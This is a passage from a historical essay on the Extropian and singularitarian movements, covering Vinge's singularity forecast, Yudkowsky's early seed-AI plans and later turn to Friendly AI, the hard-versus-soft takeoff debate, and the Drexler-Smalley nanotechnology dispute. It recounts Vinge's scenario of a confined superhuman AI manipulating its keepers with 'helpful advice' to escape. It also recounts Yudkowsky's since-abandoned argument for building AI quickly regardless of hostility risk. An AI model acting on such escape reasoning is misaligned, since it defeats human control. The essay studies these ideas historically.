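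People could also be transhumanists without expecting a sudden transformation. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critic's account of the WTA's third survey, Reynolds (2008) reports that almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause abrupt, cataclysmic social change worldwide by 2040. Most members evidently did not. According to IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, a third of the transhumanists in a later reader survey were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

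These figures can't show how tightly individual members bundled their beliefs. In the 2002 poll of Extropians, 21% expected no single breakthrough that would reshape humanity's future, and 56% were libertarians or anarchists. If all the others expected a breakthrough, the share who both expected one and were libertarians or anarchists could be anywhere from 35% to 56%. It would be 44% if the two beliefs were independent. One goal of the WTA surveys was to find the ten statements that members agreed on most, for use as a test of whether somebody was a transhumanist. Answers that are nearly unanimous reveal little about which beliefs went together within the group.

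The Extropians combined their technological forecasts with libertarian politics, whereas the World Transhumanist Association included people who shared the forecasts but not the politics. The forecasts therefore did not depend on libertarianism, which had entered the programme with its founders and the people they attracted, so a critic can't discredit molecular manufacturing or life extension by refuting anarcho-capitalism. Agreement between libertarians and socialists about the technology is also slightly better evidence for the forecasts than agreement among libertarians alone, because shared politics can't explain it. The improvement is small, though, since both groups drew on the same few writers.

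### The institute closes, 2006

On 3 May 2006, Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE*, told the list that the Extropy Institute's board had voted unanimously to close the institute. In the letter, which the institute also posted on its website as *Support our future*, she wrote that the institute "deems its mission as essentially completed".

This claim was reasonable by the letter's own definition of the mission. The institute had set out to develop a philosophy, encourage debate and create a culture of activists, and it could point to a magazine, five conferences and the mailing list. But none of these aims required anybody to extend a human life, revive a cryonics patient or build an assembler, so the institute could declare success whether or not its members' forecasts came true.

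A lack of money may also have contributed to the closure. More had admitted in 1995 that the institute was just scraping by, and a former board member later mentioned a lack of financial support in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*. Sympathetic observers were not surprised by the announcement. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) treated it as formal confirmation of something that had already happened, and a libertarian blogger put "victory" in quotation marks in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006).

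The board wanted to concentrate on the Proactionary Principle, which had come out of an online summit the institute held in 2004. Participants were responding to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know enough about its risks. *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) objects that this rule is strongly biased towards the status quo and against the progress on which human survival depends. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* summarised the alternative as moving forward and trusting human creativity to solve problems as they arise. The new campaign did not depend on private law or a market in air, but it kept the Extropians' old objection to regulators, the political belief that had always been most clearly connected to their hopes for technology.

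## The first singularitarians and their plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1993 to 2002

Max More took the singularity out of the Extropians' creed in 1998, but some members of their mailing list had already made it the centre of their plans. They wanted to create a mind more intelligent than any human's and leave the remaining problems to it, including the danger from molecular machines. They got the idea from Vernor Vinge.

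### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium at which NASA was a sponsor, gave his thirty-year forecast of superhuman intelligence and added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years already, so he committed himself to dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

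- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge also drew confidence from the number of routes, but they are less independent than they look, because he said that all but the biological one depended largely on better computer hardware. He based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and experts disagreed about how much more improvement was needed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain,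 and others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap would take about 15 years to close and the larger one about 50.

Vinge compared three speeds of problem-solving to argue that a clever machine could lead to a singularity. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can test plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests even faster would speed up progress again and could design more intelligent successors. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

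Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, since any country that banned an advance in automation would give other countries an advantage. He also rejected Drexler's hope of keeping superhuman machines in confinement or under built-in rules. He argued that a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have a year to think in about half a minute of their time, and would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. He listed human extinction among the possible results of the singularity.

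He was more open than most forecasters about how he might be wrong. Software might take many false starts, in which case intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had far exceeded the brain's computing power. If the singularity was not coming, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. He also thought enhancing human minds with computers would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, though he could not say it would be safer.

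### Yudkowsky's first forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky found the idea of the singularity in a library copy of one of Vinge's story collections. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, then that he himself had found his life's work. Within months he had put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the Web, and he announced it to the Extropians in November 1996, when he was 17. In the announcement, *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

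Ten days later he posted a letter to a stranger whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. In it, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, condensed the forecast into a short calculation:

1. Computers double in power every 18 months, because human researchers take that long to improve them.
2. Once computers match the researchers and take over the work, each doubling takes 18 months of the computers' own time.
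3. Each new generation thinks twice as fast as the last, so the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4½, and so on. The total never exceeds 36 months, so computing power "goes to infinity" within three years.
4. The brain needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the computers of 1996 managed 10¹². That gap of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, or 25 years.
5. Adding the last three years puts the singularity at about 2025.

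AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives 2021 as the result of a similar calculation in "Staring into the Singularity".

The sum is correct, and a tenfold error in the figure for the brain would move the date by only five years. The weak step is the assumption that a computer with enough operations per second can do research. Vinge had warned that the software might be the hard part. Yudkowsky told the stranger that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", comparing them to a forecast that a dish of bacteria would outweigh the world in four days. He also thought that, because bacteria can't think, the arguments might be too pessimistic.

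He was already trying to separate the singularity from the rest of the Extropian programme. That December, he and others on the list discussed a form letter to spread the idea. He wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because they were packaging the singularity and "not the cult phenomenon", and he hoped it would "infect a majority of the human race". Damien Sullivan replied in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that some members found the strong version of the singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general. He also said that not everyone on the list accepted that intelligence amplification had begun, let alone that it would reinforce itself.

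### The race against nanotechnology

By 1999 Yudkowsky had a second reason to hurry. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Molecular manufacturing will probably arrive by about 2010.
2. Governments or others will turn it into weapons, and the war that follows will probably destroy humanity.
3. Nobody can stop the technology from being developed.
4. A superhuman mind could prevent the catastrophe, and AI is the quickest way to create one.
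5. People should therefore build a superhuman AI as fast as they can, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005.

He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. His estimates changed within months. The middle column shows the dates he gave in July 1999 in *Re: IA vs. AI*, a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about whether to enhance people or build machines. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer.

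| Technology | July 1999 | *The Plan to Singularity* |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 2015 | 2010 or earlier |
| Superhuman AI | 2020 | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 | 2060 |

In 1995, *Wired* quoted Drexler as expecting molecular manufacturing in 2015. Yudkowsky combined this date with other experts' guesses and put a 95% chance on the technology arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved his middle estimate from 2012 to 2010 because of reported breakthroughs and large investments. He had no separate method for judging how hard the assembler would be to build.

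Yudkowsky feared war more than grey goo. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, in a passage that a member called den Otter quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought it could come as early as 2003. He reasoned that molecular weapons would lack the built-in limits that discourage the use of nuclear weapons. But he had little support for treating the end of the world as the default, since he admitted in the *Plan* that he found the "descent into chaos" hard to picture and knew of no account of what such weapons could do at each stage of development.

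If molecular manufacturing was ten years ahead of AI, as his own dates suggested, delaying it by ten years would have helped as much as speeding up AI by ten. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained why he opposed even regulating nanotechnology. He argued that rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, that a law against it would lead to laws against AI, and that transhumanists would waste their effort sabotaging one another. He acknowledged that this attitude came from the movement's roots in anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction, but added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". His arguments were close to Drexler's against a ban. They would persuade few people who thought governments could sometimes cooperate, so on this point the Extropians' politics affected which technical plan looked sensible.

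Den Otter proposed escaping to Mars while researchers worked on uploading. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the danger of "Powers", the list's word for minds vastly beyond human ones. Yudkowsky replied in the *Re: Yudkowsky's AI* thread that the chance of reaching Mars in time was effectively zero. The *Plan* was less dismissive of escape, and made survival stations, probably in space, the top priority if nanotechnology came first.

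He answered the objection that the AI might be hostile by saying that people should build it quickly "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". He thought the chance of a future with neither devouring nanomachines nor a superhuman mind was "as close to zero as makes no difference". By this reasoning, waiting meant almost certain death, so building an AI with some chance of being benevolent was the better bet.

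The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the forecast about nanotechnology. Suppose a hurried AI has a 50% chance of turning out well and a careful one, finished later, has a 90% chance. If molecular weapons have a 70% chance of killing everyone before the careful AI is ready, waiting gives humanity a 27% chance (0.3 × 0.9), and hurrying is right. If that risk is only 5%, waiting gives an 86% chance, and hurrying lowers it to 50%. The conclusion also depends on the dates. If molecular manufacturing had been due in 2040, AI would have arrived twenty years earlier without being hurried, on Yudkowsky's own figures.

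It is harder to say how much this argument caused his own hurry. In 1998 he wrote that he would be about as dedicated whether the chance of a bad outcome was 0% or 90%, and asked why anyone should put off the choice between singularity and extinction. In 1999 he insisted that his haste came only from the danger of waiting and had nothing to do with the meaning of life. That may be true, but he had already wanted the singularity as fast as possible in 1996, before he made this argument.

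### The Singularity Institute and SL4

The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky modeled it on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found original strategies in games and circuit design. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would use early versions to find bugs in their programs, and the profits would pay for an entire industry to improve the AI.

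Yudkowsky estimated that a nonprofit organisation would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At the time he knew of three people who might help part-time. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The institute soon dropped the plan for an open-source industry, because he now believed that a small private team could build the seed AI with fewer resources.

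On its website that October, it said its best guess was that its own AI would surpass people "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It warned that this was only a guess, as always in basic research, and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outwards until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely.

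The dates assumed that his group would speed up progress. He had written in *Re: Singularity?* that the 2020 estimate was his guess at how long the rest of the field would need "if I'm not running things". In October 2000 one member of the Extropians' list argued in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* that overconfident dates had made the whole field a joke to outsiders. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might come by 2020, in 2520, or the next day.

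Yudkowsky recruited selectively. He sorted people by "shock level", the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, from everyday gadgets at level zero to the singularity at level four. He advised writers not to take readers up more than two levels at once, so an article for beginners could mention nanotechnology and AI but not superintelligent Powers. He estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful singularitarian, and perhaps a tenth as many if the readers already accepted nanotechnology. In 2001 he started a mailing list called SL4, after the highest level. Its members could discuss the details of superhuman AI without first defending the idea, but the list was also less likely to attract people who thought the singularity was impossible.

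### The turn to Friendly AI

Until 1998 Yudkowsky was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. This belief rested on the view that right and wrong are facts any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover, and that discovering them is enough to make it act on them. If so, programmers need not worry about what goals an AI starts with. In another *Re: Yudkowsky's AI* post, from March 1999, he still expected enough intelligence to lead to "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with".

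He gave up the belief in stages. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he was still certain that such minds would be ethical, but no longer certain that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He found this prospect bearable because humanity would at least die "giving birth to something greater". In July 1999 he told the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity.

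By the time the institute opened, its website promised a friendly AI only "with respect to our proposed AI design", which made safety something engineers had to achieve. In the April 2001 edition of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that the invention of "Friendly AI" had made his old view that superintelligent meant super-ethical "a bit more complicated". He now allowed that there might be no objective morality to discover. In that case, a more intelligent machine would only be better at pursuing its goals, and its makers would have to give it good ones.

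*Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, proposed a way to make an AI benevolent. Benevolence would be the AI's highest goal, and it would pursue everything else, including more intelligence, only as a means to that end. Because the programmers would inevitably describe benevolence imperfectly, the AI would treat their description as evidence of what they meant and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky also argued that people were wrong to expect machines to share human drives such as selfishness and resentment, because evolution had produced those drives and programmers could leave them out. The *Principles* added that a friendly AI would have to equal or exceed people at philosophy, so that it would not be limited to one group's idea of altruism. This was a large change from leaving morality to the machine, but the plan still relied on the AI to correct its programmers'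 mistakes, and therefore on the programmers to build that ability correctly.

Yudkowsky dates the full reversal to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of a series of autobiographical posts, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realising what they would have done. He had assumed that if a plan was the best one available, carrying it out was reasonably safe. He rejects this assumption in the post because people can choose the best available course and still be killed. This also undercuts the argument from the race, since a hurried AI could have killed everyone even if it had been a better bet than nanotechnology. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

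Much of the original picture survived, including the belief that a small group could decide the future of humanity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, still begins with Good's self-improving machines, but it gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In the *Plan*, rapid self-improvement would allow a few programmers to rescue everyone in time. After the reversal, it meant that the programmers might have no time to correct a mistake in the AI's goals, so the first team to finish could cause the disaster it had hoped to prevent.

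Yudkowsky gave up this comforting belief because he found the argument for it unsound. He did so before even his earliest date for a war had passed, so he was not responding to a failed prediction. He did not similarly revise his expectation of a rapid runaway, although members of the Extropians' list had been questioning it since 1996.

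## Fast or gradual: the dispute over AI takeoff, 1998 to 2026

Most people who discussed the singularity on the Extropians' list expected machines to surpass humans eventually, but they disagreed about how fast. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. The speed matters for safety because people can correct their mistakes during a slow takeoff but may get only one attempt during a fast one.

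### The 1998 symposium

Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea, so he organised a debate. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that he had invited 34 people to comment, in up to 1,500 words each, on Vernor Vinge's writings. Thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September anyone on the list could join in.

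The list of people invited to comment, which Hanson published in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, also included Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. None of them commented, so the thirteen replies are a poor guide to what informed people thought. The replies do show that the circle was divided, since at least five of the writers doubted that the world would change suddenly.

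Hanson disputed that a clever machine would improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. In the usual version of the argument, a machine engineer makes itself 1% smarter, then achieves the next 1% more quickly. This assumes that the task stays equally hard, but if engineers make the easiest improvements first, later ones take more work. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and decades of better design software had not sped up Moore's law. Hanson also argued that faster calculation brings a one-time drop in the cost of some kinds of production, which raises the economy's output but not necessarily its later growth rate.

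Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow human-level AI, because thinking faster is not the same as thinking better. The world already had billions of human-level minds, including cognitive scientists, and they had not raised human intelligence. He also doubted that a superhuman mind could transform the world in days, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

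Anders Sandberg added that advanced technology needs specialists in many fields, so a small group can hardly get far ahead of everyone else. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, warned that a million times more computing power might only turn a model of an insect's mind into "a lot of very fast insects".

### How Yudkowsky and Vinge replied

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about the jump from human-level AI the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a machine with all human abilities would already be well beyond human level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue inside his head, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and check a million moves in a fraction of a second. He argued that an AI could similarly perceive program code as directly as people see shapes. He also didn't think the slow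 growth of human intelligence was a guide to how fast AI would improve, since people can't rewire their own brains.

This is a good answer about programming, but it doesn't explain how a laboratory experiment could run faster. For changes in the physical world, Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology. He expected the AI to become intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", and he told the list he took Drexler's word that this was possible. His forecast of a sudden transformation therefore partly depended on molecular manufacturing, as many other beliefs in the circle did.

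He also conceded several times that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and he admitted that any mind might get stuck at that level. He thought an AI could stall there for ten years at most.

In posts on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson discussed a version of Yudkowsky's calculation about self-improving computers in which the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. But he objected that if more minds make computers improve faster, past progress should have kept pace with the number of researchers. He doubted that it had, and didn't expect that doubling the researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe "a plausible situation".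 He still expected the singularity between one hour and one year after somebody built a superhuman AI. He believed it would happen at all mainly because he thought he could build such an AI himself.

Vinge also expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. When he ranked the possibilities for the list, he put a very hard takeoff first. He put no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He suggested a rule that would explain such a failure, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which each tenfold improvement in hardware adds only a fixed amount to what software can do.

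Vinge proposed a way to tell whether the singularity was coming. He would bet on failure if people kept building large systems by conventional, predictable engineering, but he thought the singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology. Engineers now train neural networks on data instead of writing out all their rules, so the field has taken the path he associated with success. He had offered the test as speculation, but it was one of the few claims in the debate that could be checked against later events.

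The discussion disappointed Hanson, who complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing and speed but would not elaborate on or defend them in public. He said the same of Drexler.

### A simple model of takeoff

Yudkowsky had his own complaint. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson quotes him as saying that the debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". A very simple one shows where the two sides parted. Let *I* stand for an AI's intelligence, and suppose it grows at the rate

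d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*ᵏ

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and its intelligence takes the same time to double again and again. If *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is above 1, each takes less time. Starting with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 a year gives these results:

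| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 30 | 6.25 | 20.1 | No value |

With *k* = 2, the doublings take 5 years, then 2½, then 1¼, and the total never exceeds ten years. Yudkowsky's calculation about computers has the same form. In the table, the three curves are still fairly close after five years, and the explosion comes almost entirely in the last year, so the early record does little to settle the dispute.

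The model is only an illustration. *I* has no agreed unit, real machines can't become infinitely intelligent, and *k* may change as they improve. Growth can also be very fast without *k* exceeding 1. An AI whose intelligence doubled every month would be 4,096 times as intelligent after a year, even though the doubling time stayed the same.

Hanson's examples of improvements getting harder imply that *k* is no more than about 1. Damien Sullivan assumed it was 1 when he asked the list why growth would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky used 2 in his illustration, but in *Singularity Analysis* he described a value that changes. He thought each gain would lead to a smaller one while an AI could only tidy up its code, then to one at least as large once it understood its own design. He expected "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards". The equation doesn't cover More's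 point about experiments and slow organisations, which concerns how quickly the world responds to intelligence.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that the economy has a slow growth mode, in which people's preference for having things now limits investment, and a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He thought the switch to fast growth might come in about a century and a half.

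Computer chips provide some of the best evidence on *k*. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which supports Hanson's claim that design gets harder. But the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over roughly the same forty years, so keeping each doubling on schedule took only about 16% more researchers than the one before. If the chips did the research themselves, each doubling could provide up to 100% more research capacity, so progress would accelerate and *k* would be above 1.

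That conclusion holds only if computers can replace everything research needs. If AI did 90% of the work a thousand times faster, but the other 10%, such as building factories and waiting for experiments, took as long as before, the whole project would go only about ten times faster. More's objection holds up better than Hanson's against the evidence from chips, because it concerns the part of the work that computers can't speed up.

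### From SL4 to the 2008 debate

The argument continued on Yudkowsky's SL4 list. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who posted there, came to hold an intermediate position he called a semi-hard takeoff. He doubted that an AI could go from human to superhuman level in five minutes, but thought it might in about five years. That is a soft takeoff under the definitions used here, but five years would give governments little time to prepare.

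In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to separate ideas that people had been running together under one name. His post, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called) lists on its website, described three schools of thought. LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, links each to a leading figure:

- Accelerating change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technology improves exponentially, so people who expect steady progress underestimate the future.
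- The event horizon, Vinge's school: nobody can foresee what happens after minds surpass ours.
- The intelligence explosion, Good's school: minds that improve themselves set off a runaway process.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trends to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds would not change the pace of progress. People could therefore all say they believed in the singularity while expecting incompatible futures, and surveying them only about "the singularity" would overstate their agreement.

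Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". They disagreed largely about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that economic history gives little guidance, because every past invention, including farming and computers, left the design of the human brain unchanged. He added that fairly little evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, so a modest change in a mind's design could have enormous effects.

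Hanson answered that tools often improve one another, but that the easy gains usually run out. He thought intelligence depended more on a large stock of knowledge than on a few deep insights about design. A project would have to build that stock gradually, and would do better trading with others than working alone. He did expect the economy eventually to grow far faster than it does today, but with many participants sharing in the growth.

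Later progress has given both sides some support. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, notes that AI systems passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold in July 2025, and have since found new flaws in software. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that one underlying technology produced all these results. This favours Yudkowsky, since Hanson had expected progress to come from many separate pieces. But the systems learned from vast quantities of human writing, and several competing companies built them over several years, which is closer to Hanson's picture. No AI has yet carried out the whole process of designing its successor without human help, so the central claim about foom remains untested.

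The two men debated live in 2011, but the dispute did not end in agreement. The collected edition also includes Yudkowsky's long paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In it he took an economist's approach and asked how much further an AI improves when it reinvests its intelligence in itself, which is close to asking for the value of *k*.

### More's brakes, and AI that works on AI

In 2025 More returned to his old argument in two essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. He still expected a surge. He thought companies would be slow to reorganise around AI, as they had been with electricity and personal computers. He added that regulations differ between countries and that many people distrust new technology. He still denied that human-level AI would lead automatically to superintelligence.

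A reader of the second essay questioned whether technology was accelerating at all, citing figures that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. The person who replied, apparently More himself, agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and that "so far we have seen no sign" of AI changing that. He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead of a smooth rise. Yudkowsky does expect a break, and if growth looks normal until it comes, decades of normal growth are not evidence against it.

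AI research itself is a better place to look for an early sign. Clark claims that AI progress is accelerating. This would happen if *k* were above 1, but also if companies spent more on chips and staff each year. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to compare how fast the work goes with and without AI's help on the same budget.

AI already contributes to AI development. According to an article from the University of Sydney, models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them, but a model never edits its own internal settings while running, and people still start every round of improvement. This fairly describes how present systems differ from the self-rewriting program Yudkowsky imagined in 1998. But it doesn't show that takeoff must be slow, because the rounds could keep getting shorter even if a person started each one.

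### Speed, danger and strategy

The leading participants who agreed about the speed of takeoff disagreed about how dangerous it was and what to do about it, which suggests that these beliefs did not come as a package.

| Who | Speed | Danger | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998 | Very fast | Possible extinction, especially in an arms race | Compare scenarios and watch for signs |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | An hour to a year | A risk worth taking | Build it as soon as possible |
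| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Very fast | Extreme, unless the AI has the right goals | Learn how to specify goals first |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Fast | Serious only if the builders make a bad mistake | Give the AI good values |
| Hanson, 1998 | Gradual at first | Not a main concern | Keep analysing what comes afterwards |
| More, 1998 | Years, decades or longer | Not a main concern | Nothing special |

Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because he reversed his view of the danger while still expecting a fast takeoff. Speed continued to affect his reasoning. He writes on his website that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future. Those goals would then be extremely important, but someone who trusted such a mind to find the right goals for itself, as he once did, could accept the same premise without alarm.

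People who expected a fast takeoff also disagreed about strategy. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that expects rapid self-improvement, says people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. It proposes a delay until 2040. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because he feared molecular weapons. That fear largely explains why the two plans differ.

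The link was stronger among people who expected gradual change. Hanson and More both wrote about the singularity with little sense of emergency, and with good reason, since a slow takeoff leaves more time to fix mistakes. But people who doubted that machines would take over did not always stay reassured. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the symposium that superintelligent machines might not compete with people at all. Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis that followed years of work on AI and growing doubts about it.

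Disagreement over takeoff also did not end the circle's agreement on other subjects. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about takeoff for ten years when, after their 2008 debate, Hanson wrote a post called "We Agree: Get Froze", which recommended cryonics. Yudkowsky followed it with one of his own. Hanson believed in cryonics but not in a hard takeoff, so a critic could not assume that the two beliefs always went together.

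Professional background may explain part of the split. In an exchange Hanson (1998) posted as *Singularity*, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the strong version and preferred the soft one. Hanson asked whether these technologists all meant the same thing, and why none of them had published a coherent analysis. According to More, the idea of overnight change came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a Bible parody in which the singularity appears to each man in the language of his own profession.

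Vinge noticed that wanting beliefs to be true could also hold them together. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge admitted that he badly wanted to agree. He warned that his enthusiasm was a reason to be careful. Many successful ideologies had paired those two claims whether or not they were true, he said, though he added that sometimes both are.

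## Molecular manufacturing loses its case with scientists and funders, 2000 to 2006

Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff relied partly on Drexler's claim that molecular machines were possible. Few people who controlled American research funding accepted this claim. From 2000 the government spent heavily on "nanotechnology", but by then the word covered almost any work on very small structures, and the programme did not include Drexler's assembler.

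### The government's initiative and Joy's warning

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal nanotechnology research, dates from 2000, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its first budget request, for 2001, was $464 million. By 2004 the request had reached $849 million, according to the House Committee on Science's (2003) report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) describes the kind of work that had made scientists hopeful. Researchers had made a transistor from a single carbon molecule, a molecule that spun like a wheel, and an abacus with single molecules for beads, though they had made each device slowly and one at a time.

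In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a new kind of danger because their products could copy themselves and a small group could use the technologies without rare materials or large factories. He took the grey goo scenario from *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had argued against a ban, but Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

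Joy had once doubted that nanotechnology would arrive soon. He changed his mind after hearing that molecular electronics had become practical. This was a poor reason, because a molecular transistor doesn't show that a machine can build things by positioning reactive molecules. But he was a prominent technologist with no stake in Drexler's programme, and his essay spread the fear of self-copying machines to a much larger audience.

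### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was a leading advocate of the NNI, gave the best-known scientific reply. He had once called himself a fan of Drexler, but in *Scientific American* in September 2001 he argued that an assembler could not work, for two reasons.

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would not have enough room to work. When two atoms form a bond, a dozen or so neighbouring atoms affect the result, and he thought an assembler would need a finger to control each one. Fingers are made of atoms too, so none can be thinner than one atom. At most twelve spheres can touch another sphere of the same size, so a dozen of the thinnest possible fingertips would enclose an atom completely and leave no room for the object being built.

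The "sticky fingers" objection was that the arm's fingers would have trouble releasing atoms. A finger picks up a carbon atom by bonding to it, and breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. The atom will therefore stay on the finger unless the object being built holds it more firmly or the arm has some way to break the bond. Garfinkel had raised a similar problem in 1990.

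Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed such fingers. Ribosomes show that precise construction is possible without them. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine can grip the whole molecule and bring its reactive end to the right spot. It then has to position two objects instead of a dozen atoms.

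Drexler's side also had a worked example of letting go. Ralph Merkle and a colleague, Stephen Walch, had calculated how a tool could add one carbon atom to a diamond surface:

1. The tool holds the atom at its tip by a double bond.
2. It lowers the atom onto a pair of carbon atoms on the surface. The atom bonds to them without having to overcome any energy barrier.
3. The tool turns 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond.
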